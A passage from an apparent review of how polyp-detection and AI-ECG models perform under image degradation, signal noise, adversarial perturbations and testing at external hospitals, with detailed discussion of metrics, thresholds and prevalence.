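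Retraining on every setting narrowed the range of specificity to 55–63%, although chance could explain that improvement (p = 0.19). When the system was trained on a single extreme setting, specificity fell as low as 31% at one of the other settings. Commercial products may have been trained on a wider range of settings than this research system, but a hospital could reasonably ask a supplier which settings it used for its training images.

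The best way to check results from artificially degraded images is to test on real images of the same tissue that differ in quality. Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, built such a set for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. For each of 117 patients, a researcher picked three video frames of the same spot, one each of high, moderate and low quality. The poorer frames had problems such as mucus, blur or a gullet that the endoscopist had not fully expanded.

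| Frames | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.83 | 85% | 67% |
| Moderate quality | 0.80 | 62% | 78% |
| Low quality | 0.71 | 47% | 83% |

When image quality fell from high to moderate, AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity fell by 23 percentage points and specificity rose by 11. The system still ranked the images almost as well, but its scores had dropped, so many cancers or precancers no longer reached the threshold. This resembles what happened to the chest X-ray model at Stanford. A lower threshold would probably have recovered some of the lost sensitivity. On low-quality frames the ranking got worse, so a new threshold would have helped less.

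The team then trained a second system on about ten times as many images, taken from video of varied quality, and also changed its pretraining and architecture. Sensitivity on the low-quality frames rose from 47% to 78%. Pretraining on endoscopic images alone raised AUROC at every level of quality, but most on the best frames. The AUROC gap between the best and worst frames therefore grew from 0.12 to 0.19. The model was better on both, but a developer who reported only the gap would have called it less robust.

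### Training on degraded images

An obvious remedy for errors caused by blur is to add blur to the training data. Wu, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DepthPolyp*, using software that outlines polyps. They trained each network once on clean images and once on degraded ones, then tested both versions on both kinds of image. Every degraded image had motion blur and altered brightness and contrast. Four in five also had bright spots that imitated reflections, and some had compression artefacts, fog or distortion.

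The paper's own model, DepthPolyp, also learns to estimate how far each part of the picture is from the camera. The idea is that blur and glare disturb colour and texture more than shape. The table gives Dice overlap on images from the same collection as the training images, with the training condition before the arrow and the test condition after it.

| Network | Clean → clean | Clean → degraded | Degraded → clean | Degraded → degraded |
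|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 0.872 | 0.648 | 0.849 | 0.803 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.896 | 0.823 |
| PraNet | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.884 | 0.842 |
| CFFormer | 0.905 | 0.756 | 0.890 | 0.840 |
| DepthPolyp | 0.911 | 0.813 | 0.891 | 0.853 |

Networks trained on clean images scored 0.10 to 0.22 lower on degraded images than on clean ones. Training on degraded images recovered much of the loss and lowered scores on clean images by at most 0.023. But the degraded test images were made the same way as the degraded training images, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of faults.

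Wu and colleagues also tested networks on 273 real frames with blur and glare, from five sequences in a collection drawn from several hospitals. DepthPolyp scored 0.679 and PraNet 0.676, a negligible difference with only five sequences. DepthPolyp's lead had been much larger on artificially degraded images from three collections, at 0.779 to 0.723. Wu and colleagues regard the results on real frames as evidence that their recipe is realistic, even though DepthPolyp's lead almost disappeared there. All the networks they tested on these frames had been trained on degraded images, so the comparison does not show how much that training helped.

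Bai and Liu applied six faults one at a time, at three strengths each, to 100 test images. Their best model scored 0.888 on clean images, and its score fell furthest under severe overexposure, to 0.840. The drops in their tests are much smaller than those in the table, perhaps because Wu and colleagues applied several faults to every image at once. When Bai and Liu ran the same model on another public collection without adding any fault, it scored 0.79, a drop about twice as large as the one from severe overexposure.

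An average Dice score can also hide missed polyps, as *Metrics or Mirage?* (2026) found when it re-tested five models that outline polyps. If a model scores 0.9 on each of nine polyps and misses a tenth completely, its average is still 0.81. A model that outlines all ten a little loosely could have the same average but would be much safer.

### Faults in ECG recordings

An ECG picks up interference as well as the heart's signal. Other muscles add fast, irregular spikes when a patient shivers or tenses up. Breathing can make the whole tracing drift slowly up and down, an effect called baseline wander. Mains electricity adds a steady hum. Electrodes may shift on the skin or come loose, and a loose electrode can blank out one or more of the twelve views, called leads. Staff may also stick an electrode in the wrong place or swap two cables.

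Researchers have tested ECG software against such faults since at least 1984, when *A noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors* described a method that mixes recorded noise into clean ECGs at a chosen strength. Work on noise removal, such as *CLEAR* (2026), still cites it. The method's database contains three half-hour noise recordings, which *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) lists as baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion. Ibrahim and colleagues took their noise from the electrode-motion recording.

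Researchers usually give the strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(signal amplitude / noise amplitude).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the noise has a tenth of the signal's amplitude, at 10 dB about a third, and at 6 dB half. But studies measure the signal's amplitude differently. The original method's software uses the height of the QRS complex, the tall spike of each heartbeat, while other studies use the whole signal, so 10 dB in one paper may mean more or less noise than 10 dB in another.

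**Muscle noise.** *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) treats 10 dB as a realistic level of muscle noise for portable recorders, because earlier work had measured about that level. Its model lost little accuracy at 10 dB. Atrial fibrillation may be fairly easy to detect in noisy signals, since the irregular timing of the QRS spikes remains visible after noise has hidden the smaller waves.

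Tasks that depend on the shape of a beat are harder. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) added computer-generated random noise, a common stand-in for muscle noise, to ECGs containing 5,374 beats. The model's accuracy in classifying beats hardly changed down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB. At 6 dB it fell, mainly for beats that start in the ventricles, which the model recognises by their shape, and for two rarer types.

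The same model tolerated baseline wander, or drift, well. At 6 dB, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.848 to 0.843 over all beats. It fell from 0.561 to 0.541 when every type of beat counted equally, however common it was.

A hospital system may filter out such drift before it reaches the model. *TRACE* (2026) tested models with a wave that rises and falls once every five seconds, which the usual ECG filter would have removed. Testing without the filter shows how the model performs on its own, but it overstates the risk for a system whose filter works.

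**Missing leads.** *HeartBeatAI* (2026) blanked out up to three random leads in each recording. With three leads missing, an earlier design's F1 score, averaged equally over diagnoses, fell by more than 35%, while the new model's fell by 14%. The paper credits a component that gives more weight to the remaining leads. Developers can also train a model to handle the problem. *TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained one on noisy ECGs and ECGs with leads removed, and it came first or second among the models compared across a range of signal conditions. In practice, a device should easily recognise a completely flat lead and could prompt staff to reattach the electrode.

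A misplaced electrode produces an ECG tracing that looks normal but differs from the one the model should have received. In the simulations in *Quantifying variabilities in cardiac digital twin models of the electrocardiogram* (2024), moving the electrodes mostly changed the height of the waves and left their overall shape intact. Moving the chest electrodes had the largest effect because they are closest to the heart.

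*LVCG* (2026) treated the heart's electrical activity as an arrow in three-dimensional space that each lead measures from a fixed direction, and then rotated those directions. Its model's performance changed little under moderate rotations but was much worse under extreme ones, such as 150 degrees. The paper notes that none of its recordings came from patients with electrodes known to be misplaced.

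Swapping the two arm cables changes an ECG more than a small electrode displacement does. Lead I is the voltage at the left arm minus the voltage at the right arm, so a swap inverts it, and leads II and III change places. Good results under moderate rotation are therefore weak evidence that a model would perform well after a swap.

### Perturbations chosen to cause an error

An adversarial perturbation is a small change calculated to make a model fail, so it tests the worst case. Han and colleagues showed in 2020 that such changes to an ECG can be smooth enough to resemble a natural heartbeat and still lead a model to the wrong diagnosis. Jia and Liao (2025) tested defences against this attack on PTB-XL, a public collection of hospital ECGs. The attack cut an ordinary model's F1 from 0.796 to 0.532. Their own method, causal physiological representation learning (CPR), trains a model to rely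 on the waves of the heartbeat and ignore the background between them, and it scored 0.632 under attack. Training on examples of the attack worked better, at 0.712, but takes far more computing. Natural faults are not chosen to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, so a model that fails under attack may still cope well with the noise from a shivering patient. A defence against attacks may also not help with ordinary differences between datasets. On unattacked ECGs from another collection, the ordinary model scored 0.546 and CPR 0.541.

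### Problems that degradation cannot imitate

A corruption test covers only the faults its designers thought of, and some difficult inputs have no faults. *TRUE-Colon* (2026) ran four polyp detectors on frames from real colonoscopies and picked out examples that all four failed on. Some had reflections, motion blur or an instrument in the way, which a developer could simulate. Others showed a flat lesion, and flatness is not a fault in the image.

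A model that tolerates one kind of fault may still perform poorly on data from a new hospital. The HeartBeatAI model kept most of its performance with three leads missing and reached an F1 of 0.99 on recordings from sources used in training, but *HeartBeatAI* reports serious limitations on recordings from a source left out of training.

Unfamiliar diseases pose a different problem from degraded inputs. Ibrahim and colleagues found that filters which reject noisy ECGs can recognise unusable recordings almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but the best of them reached an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.80 for heart conditions missing from their training data. In colonoscopy, Scheeve and colleagues excluded 117 polyps that were neither adenomas nor hyperplastic, a group that would include any sessile serrated lesions (SSLs). Their curves therefore do not show how the networks would classify an SSL, even in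 a sharp image.

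## Testing polyp detectors in other hospitals and countries

Artificially degraded images leave out most differences between hospitals, including those in patients, endoscopes and doctors' habits. External validation tests a finished model on recordings from hospitals that played no part in its training, so it covers all of these differences at once. Polyp detectors have done almost perfectly in some of these tests and poorly in others, partly because researchers measure success differently.

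### From Israel to Japan

*The unreasonable effectiveness of AI CADe polyp detectors* (Shor, Yamano and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the most favourable results. The researchers trained a polyp detector on 3,611 full-length colonoscopy videos from two Israeli hospitals, then tested it without retraining on videos from a third Israeli hospital and two university hospitals in Japan. The health technology company Verily funded the work.

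| | Israeli test hospital | Japanese test hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 1,393 | 354 |
| Average length | 13 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Polyps | 956 | 721 |
| Polyps per procedure | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Polyps found at 0.5 false alarms per minute | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Polyps found at 1 false alarm per minute | 97.2% | 98.9% |

Each polyp counted once, however long it was in view. At the lower false alarm rate, the detector missed about 20 of the 721 Japanese polyps and would have raised about 11 false alarms in a 22-minute examination. Two gastroenterologists had independently marked the polyps in each video, and a more senior doctor settled disagreements.

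For Japan, the team did adjust the area of the picture that the detector analysed, because the endoscopes there had a different screen layout. They also used a second model to cut out footage recorded outside the body. A supplier could do the same when installing a product, but the result applies only to a detector set up for the local equipment.

Shor and colleagues compared the countries at equal rates of false alarms rather than at equal settings. The detector pools its output over neighbouring frames, and the settings for this step balance missed polyps against false alarms. The team varied these settings and measured sensitivity at 0.5 false alarms per minute separately for each country. A hospital would normally receive a product with fixed settings, and those that give 0.5 false alarms per minute in Israel might give more or fewer in Japan, much as a fixed threshold worked poorly for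 the chest X-ray model at Stanford.

The Japanese test may also have been easier. Procedures there lasted longer, and doctors often spent time examining a polyp after finding it. The longer a polyp stays in view, the more frames the detector has to recognise it. This could have hidden a small drop in performance from the change of country.

Japanese doctors often used two techniques that were absent from the training videos. Narrow-band imaging changes the colour of the light to make the surface of the bowel lining stand out, and chromoendoscopy sprays dye to bring out edges. For polyps seen with either technique, sensitivity was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than for Japanese polyps overall.

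This is weaker evidence than it seems. The team grouped polyps by the share of their time on screen that was under the special light or dye, and the strictest group required 60%. A polyp in that group could have been visible in ordinary light for the other 40%, and the detector may have found it then. Shor and colleagues add that doctors tend to use these techniques after they have seen or suspected a polyp, when detection matters less. Their conclusion also mentions lower initial performance on dye videos, which does not match their results.

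### Measuring the difference without labels

Testing a detector in a new country usually means paying doctors to label many hours of video. Shor and colleagues designed a measure called masked medical embedding distance (MACE) to identify the footage most worth labelling without requiring any labels from the new country.

First, a neural network converts each frame into 384 numbers that summarise what is in the picture. The network learned to do this by predicting hidden parts of images. The Israeli frames then form one cloud of points and the Japanese frames another. MACE describes each cloud by its average position, μ, and its covariance, C, which captures how widely the numbers vary and which of them vary together. The distance between the clouds is

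|μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each frame had only one number, this would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance would be 9 + 1 = 10.

The distance from the Israeli footage was about 780 to 830 for Japanese footage in ordinary light, 1,450 to 1,550 in narrow-band light and 1,560 to 1,710 with dye. These values have no natural unit, so only their order means much. The order was the same with a second network, which the team trained on labelled Israeli polyps.

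The narrow-band and dye footage was therefore the most unusual as measured by MACE, but the detector still seems to have worked on it. This is consistent with Ben-David and colleagues' result, which sets only an upper limit on error. A developer could use MACE to decide what to test first, but a high value is poor evidence that the detector will fail.

### Six hospitals in five countries

*A multi-centre polyp detection and segmentation dataset for generalisability assessment* (Ali, Jha and colleagues, 2021) presents PolypGen, a public collection of 8,037 frames from more than 300 patients in Paris, Padua, Aviano, Oslo, Oxford and Alexandria. Polyp software has done much worse on this collection. Three researchers traced the polyps, and senior gastroenterologists checked the outlines and rejected 676 of 2,213 outlined still frames. If these were the hardest to outline, the remaining collection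 is easier than ordinary footage.

The team trained several networks to outline polyps, using 1,449 still frames from the first five hospitals, and tested them on images from Alexandria. The best network had a Dice overlap of 0.82 on 88 still frames but 0.71 on 432 frames from short video sequences. It scored 0.87 on large polyps, 0.84 on medium ones and 0.46 on small ones. "Small" means less than about 100 by 100 pixels on screen, so a large polyp far from the camera can count as small.

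A 2021 competition, EndoCV2021, used images from the same hospitals. Teams trained models on 3,242 frames from five hospitals, again with Alexandria held back for testing (Ali, Ghatwary and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing generalisability of deep learning-based polyp detection and segmentation methods*).

The organisers scored detectors by average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and showing boxes with lower scores finds more polyps but adds false boxes. Average precision is the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and 1 is perfect. A box is correct only if it overlaps enough with the expert's box. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The organisers averaged the results for minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95.

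This is a strict standard. Suppose the expert's box is 100 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size, but 20 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low. The boxes share 6,400 of the 13,600 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.47. Even at the most lenient level, the competition would count this as both a missed polyp and a false alarm.

The table shows how much average precision differed, in either direction, from its value on ordinary-light video from the five familiar hospitals. Each difference is an average over polyps of different sizes.

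| Detector | Average precision, all test frames | Difference on video from Alexandria | Difference on stills from Alexandria | Difference on narrow-band stills from familiar hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoLLYS_ETRI | 0.491 | 0.098 | 0.212 | 0.122 |
| JIN_ZJU | 0.478 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.062 |
| AIM_CityU | 0.450 | 0.056 | 0.134 | 0.089 |
| GECE_VISION | 0.384 | 0.069 | 0.253 | 0.056 |
| RetinaNet, a standard network | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0.086 | 0.031 |

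JIN_ZJU's average precision was about a quarter lower on video from Alexandria than on video from the familiar hospitals. But the detectors did better on selected stills from Alexandria than on any other part of the test, including video from the familiar hospitals, so the largest differences in the table are mainly improvements.

RetinaNet had the smallest differences but one of the lowest overall scores. As in the Barrett's oesophagus tests, the size of the drop is a poor guide to which system is better.

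The next competition, EndoCV2022, focused on video. Ghatwary, Chavarrias Solano and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-center analysis of deep learning methods for video polyp detection*, report an average precision of 0.334 for the winning detector and at most 0.146 for the others. The winner scored 0.677 on large polyps, 0.338 on medium ones and 0.038 on small ones. The best outlining model had a Dice of 0.787. These scores pool the hospitals, so they do not measure how much performance drops when a model is used at a new one.

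The evidence is mixed for Ghatwary and colleagues' conclusion that combining information from successive frames improves performance. The winning detector tracked polyps from frame to frame, but two others that combined frames scored below a model that apparently analysed each frame separately. The best model for outlining polyps also seems to have worked on single frames. The test set had only nine video sequences, so one difficult sequence could have changed the ranking.

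The team behind the winning detector also tested it on PolypGen's 1,537 stills. *Sources of performance variability in deep learning-based polyp detection* (Tran, Adler and colleagues, 2022) reports that its average precision ranged from 0.38 to 0.65 between hospitals. The competition's data came from the same six hospitals, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason, and some hospitals' images are harder than others. Researchers therefore can't attribute a low score at a new hospital to the move unless they know how well a locally trained model would have done there.

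Part of the variation comes from the mix of polyp sizes. At a required IoU of 0.5, the detector's average precision was 0.13 for small polyps, 0.49 for medium ones and 0.76 for large ones, averaged over the hospitals. But the hospitals also differed on large polyps alone, with an average precision of 0.91 in Aviano and 0.59 in both Oslo and Oxford.

### Starting from everyday photographs

*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (Monteiro, Corbetta and colleagues, 2025) got better results on PolypGen with a network trained on general images. DINO is a family of networks that learn without labels. One copy of the network receives a small part of a picture and learns to match the output of a second copy that receives more of it. The latest version, DINOv3, was trained on about 1.7 billion pictures selected from Instagram.

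Monteiro and colleagues left the DINO network unchanged and trained a small second network to turn the "keys" from DINO's last layer into a polyp outline. Keys are sets of numbers that DINO uses to calculate how different parts of an image relate to one another.

Models were tested on the PolypGen stills in two ways. In the multi-source test, they were trained on images from five hospitals and tested on the sixth, leaving out each hospital in turn. In the single-source test, they were trained on images from one hospital and tested on the other five. The table shows average Dice scores.

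| Network | Multi-source | Single-source |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.608 | 0.382 |
| nnU-Net | 0.651 | 0.524 |
| UM-Net, designed for polyps | 0.733 | 0.632 |
| DINO, first version | 0.712 | 0.640 |
| DINOv2 | 0.728 | 0.653 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.770 | 0.710 |
| DINOv3 | 0.800 | 0.736 |

DINOv3 trained on images from one hospital did about as well as UM-Net trained on images from five. It beat each of the three older designs in all six rounds of both tests. DINOv3 kept its lead on real images from unfamiliar hospitals, whereas DepthPolyp lost most of its lead on real frames.

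DINOv2 was trained on far more images than the original DINO but scored only slightly higher. Adding registers, extra slots where the network can store information about the whole image, helped more. Training the DINO network further on polyp images made no clear difference.

The remaining errors would matter in a clinic. The models mistook folds in the bowel wall for long polyps and sometimes mistook polyps for folds. They missed small and flat polyps and often marked a polyp in frames that contained none. Scores were much lower in Oslo and Oxford than elsewhere.

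Empty frames, which show no polyp, may explain much of the problem in Oslo, where they make up about 35% of the stills. Any mark on an empty frame gives a Dice score of zero, so a model that scored 0.8 on every frame with a polyp but also marked every empty frame would average 0.52 there. In Oxford, 99% of the stills contain a polyp, so the problem must have another cause. Monteiro and colleagues note that images from both hospitals often carry large labels added by the equipment.

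### How far to trust published scores

*Metrics or Mirage?* audited 27 papers from 2015 to 2026 that introduced networks for outlining polyps. Only one paper tested its network on data from truly unseen hospitals. Of the 27 papers, 25 omitted sensitivity, 25 omitted any measure of how far the outline strays from the polyp's true edge, and 26 reported no test of statistical significance.

The papers also divided the same public images into training and test sets in at least five incompatible ways. Nineteen used one fixed set of 1,450 training images, while others split the images at random or added more data. Researchers have still compared the resulting scores in the same tables, although the choice of split can shift Dice by more than 3 percentage points. For comparison, the best Dice on Kvasir-SEG, a popular collection, rose by about 3 points over four years, from 0.898 to 0.927, in papers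 that used the fixed split.

The audit also retrained networks on three random splits and found that whether PraNet or Polyp-PVT scored higher depended on the split. Papers also miscopied earlier scores. One later table gave a network's score as 0.936 when the original paper had reported 0.947, an error larger than some of the improvements that other papers claimed. Common programs for measuring distances between outlines differed by up to 16 pixels when given the same outlines.

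These problems make small differences between networks hard to trust, but they are too small to explain the losses at new hospitals. Polyp-PVT's published Dice on Kvasir-SEG is 0.917, but it scored 0.760 on PolypGen, a loss about five times as large as the gain from the four years of progress. The five networks in the audit averaged between 0.71 and 0.76 on PolypGen, with scores ranging from 0.45 in Oslo to 0.89 in Aviano.

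### Why the results differ

The detector from Israel had far more training data than the networks in the PolypGen tests. It learned from 86 million frames containing 2,230 different polyps, whereas the EndoCV2021 teams had 3,242 frames. The extra data probably helped, although none of these studies varied only the amount of training data. The single-source test used both fewer images and fewer hospitals, so either could explain its result. In the original PolypGen study, Ali and colleagues also trained a network on four hospitals at a time and tested it on 88 frames from Alexandria. Leaving out Aviano, which had supplied the most stills, gave a Dice score of 0.80, while leaving out Paris gave 0.76, but with so few test frames the difference could be due to chance.

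A large collection of full videos may help most by teaching a detector what normal bowel looks like. At 30 frames a second, 0.5 false alarms per minute means one in every 3,600 frames. Only about 9% of PolypGen's stills lack a polyp, so a network trained on them sees few frames in which it should mark nothing. Monteiro and colleagues blame this shortage for the false marks on frames without polyps.

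Testing on full videos does not by itself explain the good result in Japan. Stills are usually easier, as the results from Alexandria show, because researchers tend to select frames in which the polyp is clear, so testing on video should have lowered the scores. But PolypGen's sequences are short clips rather than complete examinations, and many show a polyp behind stool, under dye or already caught in a wire snare. A full video would usually include better views of the same polyp.

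Requiring an accurate outline or box explains some of the gap. Tran and colleagues' detector had a sensitivity of 68% when they required an IoU of 0.5, and 74% when they required only that the centre of the box lie on the polyp. *Metrics or Mirage?* pooled three other public collections and found a larger effect. Polyp-PVT found 79% of polyps under the strict rule and 90% when any overlap was enough, while PraNet found 66% and 81%.

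The looser rule seems closer to what doctors need from CADe. Tran and colleagues asked three gastroenterologists to rate the detector's boxes on images from over 300 patients. Every box the doctors called useless failed all the scoring rules, but the strict rules also rejected many boxes the doctors found useful. The rule that accepts any overlap with the polyp matched the doctors' ratings almost perfectly. Accurate outlines matter more when a doctor is deciding where to cut.

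Counting each polyp once appears to make the largest difference. In Brand and colleagues' test of GI Genius, sensitivity was 52 percentage points higher per polyp than per frame, compared with a gain of 6 to 15 points from relaxing the overlap rule. A detector can miss a polyp that looks small from a distance and still find it a few seconds later, when it may fill much of the screen. A competition that scores every frame would count all the early misses, whereas Shor and colleagues would count one success. Scoring the Japanese videos both ways would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the counting method alone.

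Counting each polyp once is reasonable for CADe, because a single well-timed box can be enough to alert the doctor. But a hospital can learn little from that count about how well the detector finds polyps that are in view only briefly. At 30 frames a second, the detector has 300 chances to find a polyp that is on screen for ten seconds, but only 15 to find one that appears from behind a fold for half a second. If the software also needs several positive frames in a row before it draws a box, it could easily miss the second polyp.

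## Testing cardiovascular tools in other hospitals and populations

A polyp detector may have hundreds of frames in which to find each polyp, but an AI-ECG model usually has one ten-second recording, so there is less room to disagree about how to count its successes. Results from other hospitals still vary widely, partly because people have ECGs for very different reasons.

### A model from Minnesota in two Russian cities

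The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, trained one of the first models to detect low ejection fraction from ECGs. In Mayo's own patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 86.3%. Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) then ran it on ECGs from 4,277 adults aged 35 to 69, randomly sampled from the general population of Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk (*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*). Only 26 of them (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, compared with 7.8% of the Mayo patients.

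The AUROC fell to 0.82. At Mayo's threshold the model flagged 118 people, of whom 7 had a low ejection fraction. It missed another 19 people with the condition, so its sensitivity was 26.9%. The paper calls the performance robust and reports an accuracy of 97.0%, but software that cleared everybody would have had an accuracy of 99.4%.

Attia and colleagues raised the model's sensitivity to 84.6% by lowering the threshold from 0.256 to 0.0163. The model then flagged 1,543 people, more than a third of the sample, including 22 of the 26 cases. The team chose this threshold using the same 26 cases, so it could perform worse on new people.

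The team could not say why performance fell. The Russian ECG machines filtered the signal differently, and two ways of calculating ejection fraction from the ultrasound scans agreed poorly, although the team's checks suggested that the choice of method mattered little. The Mayo patients were also sicker, since a doctor had sent each of them for a scan, so those with weak hearts may have shown clearer signs on the ECG.

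### One model for each of four hospitals

That unexpected drop led Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) to compare models trained at different hospitals in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*. They collected 221,846 ECGs from Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), and Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They trained one model per hospital, using the same network design, and tested each model at all four. The table gives the AUROCs of the Brigham and Keio models for detecting an ejection fraction below 40%.

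| Trained at | Tested at Brigham | Tested at Massachusetts General | Tested at UCSF | Tested at Keio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham | 0.913 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.915 |
| Keio | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.877 | 0.914 |

The two models did equally well at their own hospitals, so a developer who tested them only there would have thought them interchangeable. But the Brigham model did just as well in Tokyo, while the Keio model's performance fell by 0.04 to 0.07 in the United States. The limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved cannot explain this asymmetry, because its divergence and λ are the same in both directions.

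The seemingly small difference in AUROC would change a hospital's workload. When the team set both models to find 80% of cases at Massachusetts General, the positive predictive value (PPV) was 41% for the Brigham model and 27% for the Keio model. To find 100 patients with a weak heart, the hospital would need about 244 ultrasound scans with the first model and 370 with the second.

Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected that ECG machines from different makers process signals differently, for example when reducing noise, but they could not test this because no hospital had machines from several makers. Keio also supplied less than half as many ECGs as Brigham (30,836 against 75,033), and this may have mattered as much as the difference in country.

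All four models performed worse in similar groups of patients. The Brigham model's AUROC was 0.856 in patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.791 in those with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* reports the same pattern for another existing model, tested on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and scans in Leipzig, Germany. Its AUROC was 0.88 overall, but lower for atrial fibrillation, a fast heartbeat and wide QRS complexes. Yagi and colleagues point out that doctors would often order a scan for such patients anyway.

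### A finished product at four American sites

The company Anumana has since rebuilt the Mayo model as a product that detects an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested the locked product on patients from Boston, New York, Rapid City and Salt Lake City. Each patient had an ECG and an ultrasound scan no more than 30 days apart. Of the 13,960 people in the main analysis, 7.9% had a low ejection fraction. The AUROC was 0.919, the sensitivity 84.5% and the specificity 83.6%.

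Sensitivity and specificity both stayed above 80% at each site. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, lists this study among several that found substantial but variable losses in performance between institutions. That description seems too harsh, since the original model's sensitivity and specificity at Mayo were only about two percentage points higher.

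The product rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 recordings that the sites supplied because they failed its quality checks, 1,719 of them because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. If every rejection counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. These figures are pessimistic for most hospitals, because staff could repeat some of the rejected recordings. But a hospital whose machines all used the incompatible setting might get no answers until someone changed it.

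The protocol also excluded ECGs recorded while a pacemaker was driving the heartbeat, because the training data contained none. Anumana paid for the study, and its authors include inventors who could profit from the product and four Anumana employees. However, only the Mayo Clinic had access to the data, and it did the analysis.

Errors were more common near the cutoff. The product flagged 92.3% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less. The paper's counts imply that it flagged about 77% of those between 30% and 40%, and about half of those between 40% and 50%. This last group had weaker hearts than normal but counted as healthy in the test. The same software would therefore have lower sensitivity in a population with milder disease. In Carter's study, 24.3% of patients already had a diagnosis of heart failure, whereas a screening programme would look for people without one.

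### What a positive result means when fewer people are ill

In Carter and colleagues' study, 78% of results were negative. The PPV was 30.5%, and the negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) was 98.4%. These figures are enough to calculate how the product would perform elsewhere.

Of 1,000 such patients, 79 have a low ejection fraction. The product flags 220, of whom about 67 (30.5%) have the condition, and clears 780, of whom about 12 (1.6%) have it. Sensitivity is therefore 67 of 79, or about 85%. The other 153 flagged patients are false alarms among the 921 people without the condition, so specificity is about 83%. Both match the paper's reported values, apart from rounding.

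A general practice might use the product on patients of whom 2% have a low ejection fraction. The table applies the reported sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at three levels of prevalence, the lowest of which comes from the Russian sample.

| | 7.9% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 79 | 20 | 6 |
| Correctly flagged | 67 | 17 | 5 |
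| Wrongly flagged | 151 | 161 | 163 |
| PPV | 30.5% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Almost one in three flagged patients at the American hospitals has a weak heart, but fewer than one in ten would in the general practice. The AUROC would be 0.92 in both places because it does not depend on how common the condition is, so reporting only the AUROC would hide this difference. Prevalence varied even among Carter's sites, from 5.6% in New York to 9.7% in Boston, which would give PPVs of about 23% and 36%.

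The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but in Russia they did not. The original model's specificity rose to 97.4% there, so its PPV was 5.9%, about twice the table's value for that prevalence. However, it missed most cases. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reviews prospective studies and reports similar PPVs for low ejection fraction in outpatients, from 4.9% to 6.9%, compared with 32.0% to 83.3% in groups where the condition was more common. Those studies used different models and thresholds, so prevalence is probably not the only reason for the gap.

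Most external tests have been done where the condition is fairly common. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five of them, with 101,875 patients, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Prevalence ranged from 6.0% to 15.6%, so the pooled figures are of little use for screening people without symptoms.

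Attia and colleagues suggested choosing a new threshold for each population. A hospital using Anumana's product cannot easily do that, because American rules require this kind of software to report only a positive or negative result. The researchers could calculate an AUROC only because they had access to the underlying score.

A fixed threshold may also explain a result in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on data from Columbia University's hospital in New York and tested it on 16,017 patients in Boston. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.884 to 0.868, but the F1 score fell from 0.645 to 0.536. F1 includes PPV, so it would fall if fewer Boston patients had weak hearts or if Columbia's threshold suited them badly. The labels also differed, because New York's came from the ultrasound system while a language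 model extracted Boston's from doctors' discharge notes.

### Competitions on hidden ECGs

Developers who test their own model on external data can unintentionally keep adjusting it until the result looks good. The PhysioNet Challenges, annual competitions in analysing medical signals, make this harder because the organisers run each team's submitted code on unpublished recordings.

The 2020 task was to recognise 27 diagnoses in ECGs from several countries. One team, which came 12th of 41, scored 0.426 on the validation data and 0.298 on the full hidden test set, according to *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics*. The 2021 task added recordings with fewer leads. *ECG-Mamba* reports that the combined collection has 88,253 records from seven institutions.

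Researchers can lose the benefit of such a collection if they train and test a model on data from the same hospitals. *A Cross-Stage Partial Network and a Cross-Attention-Based Transformer* describes a model whose developers split the 2020 data at random into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth. Nearly all the test patients were new to the model, but they came from hospitals represented in the training data.

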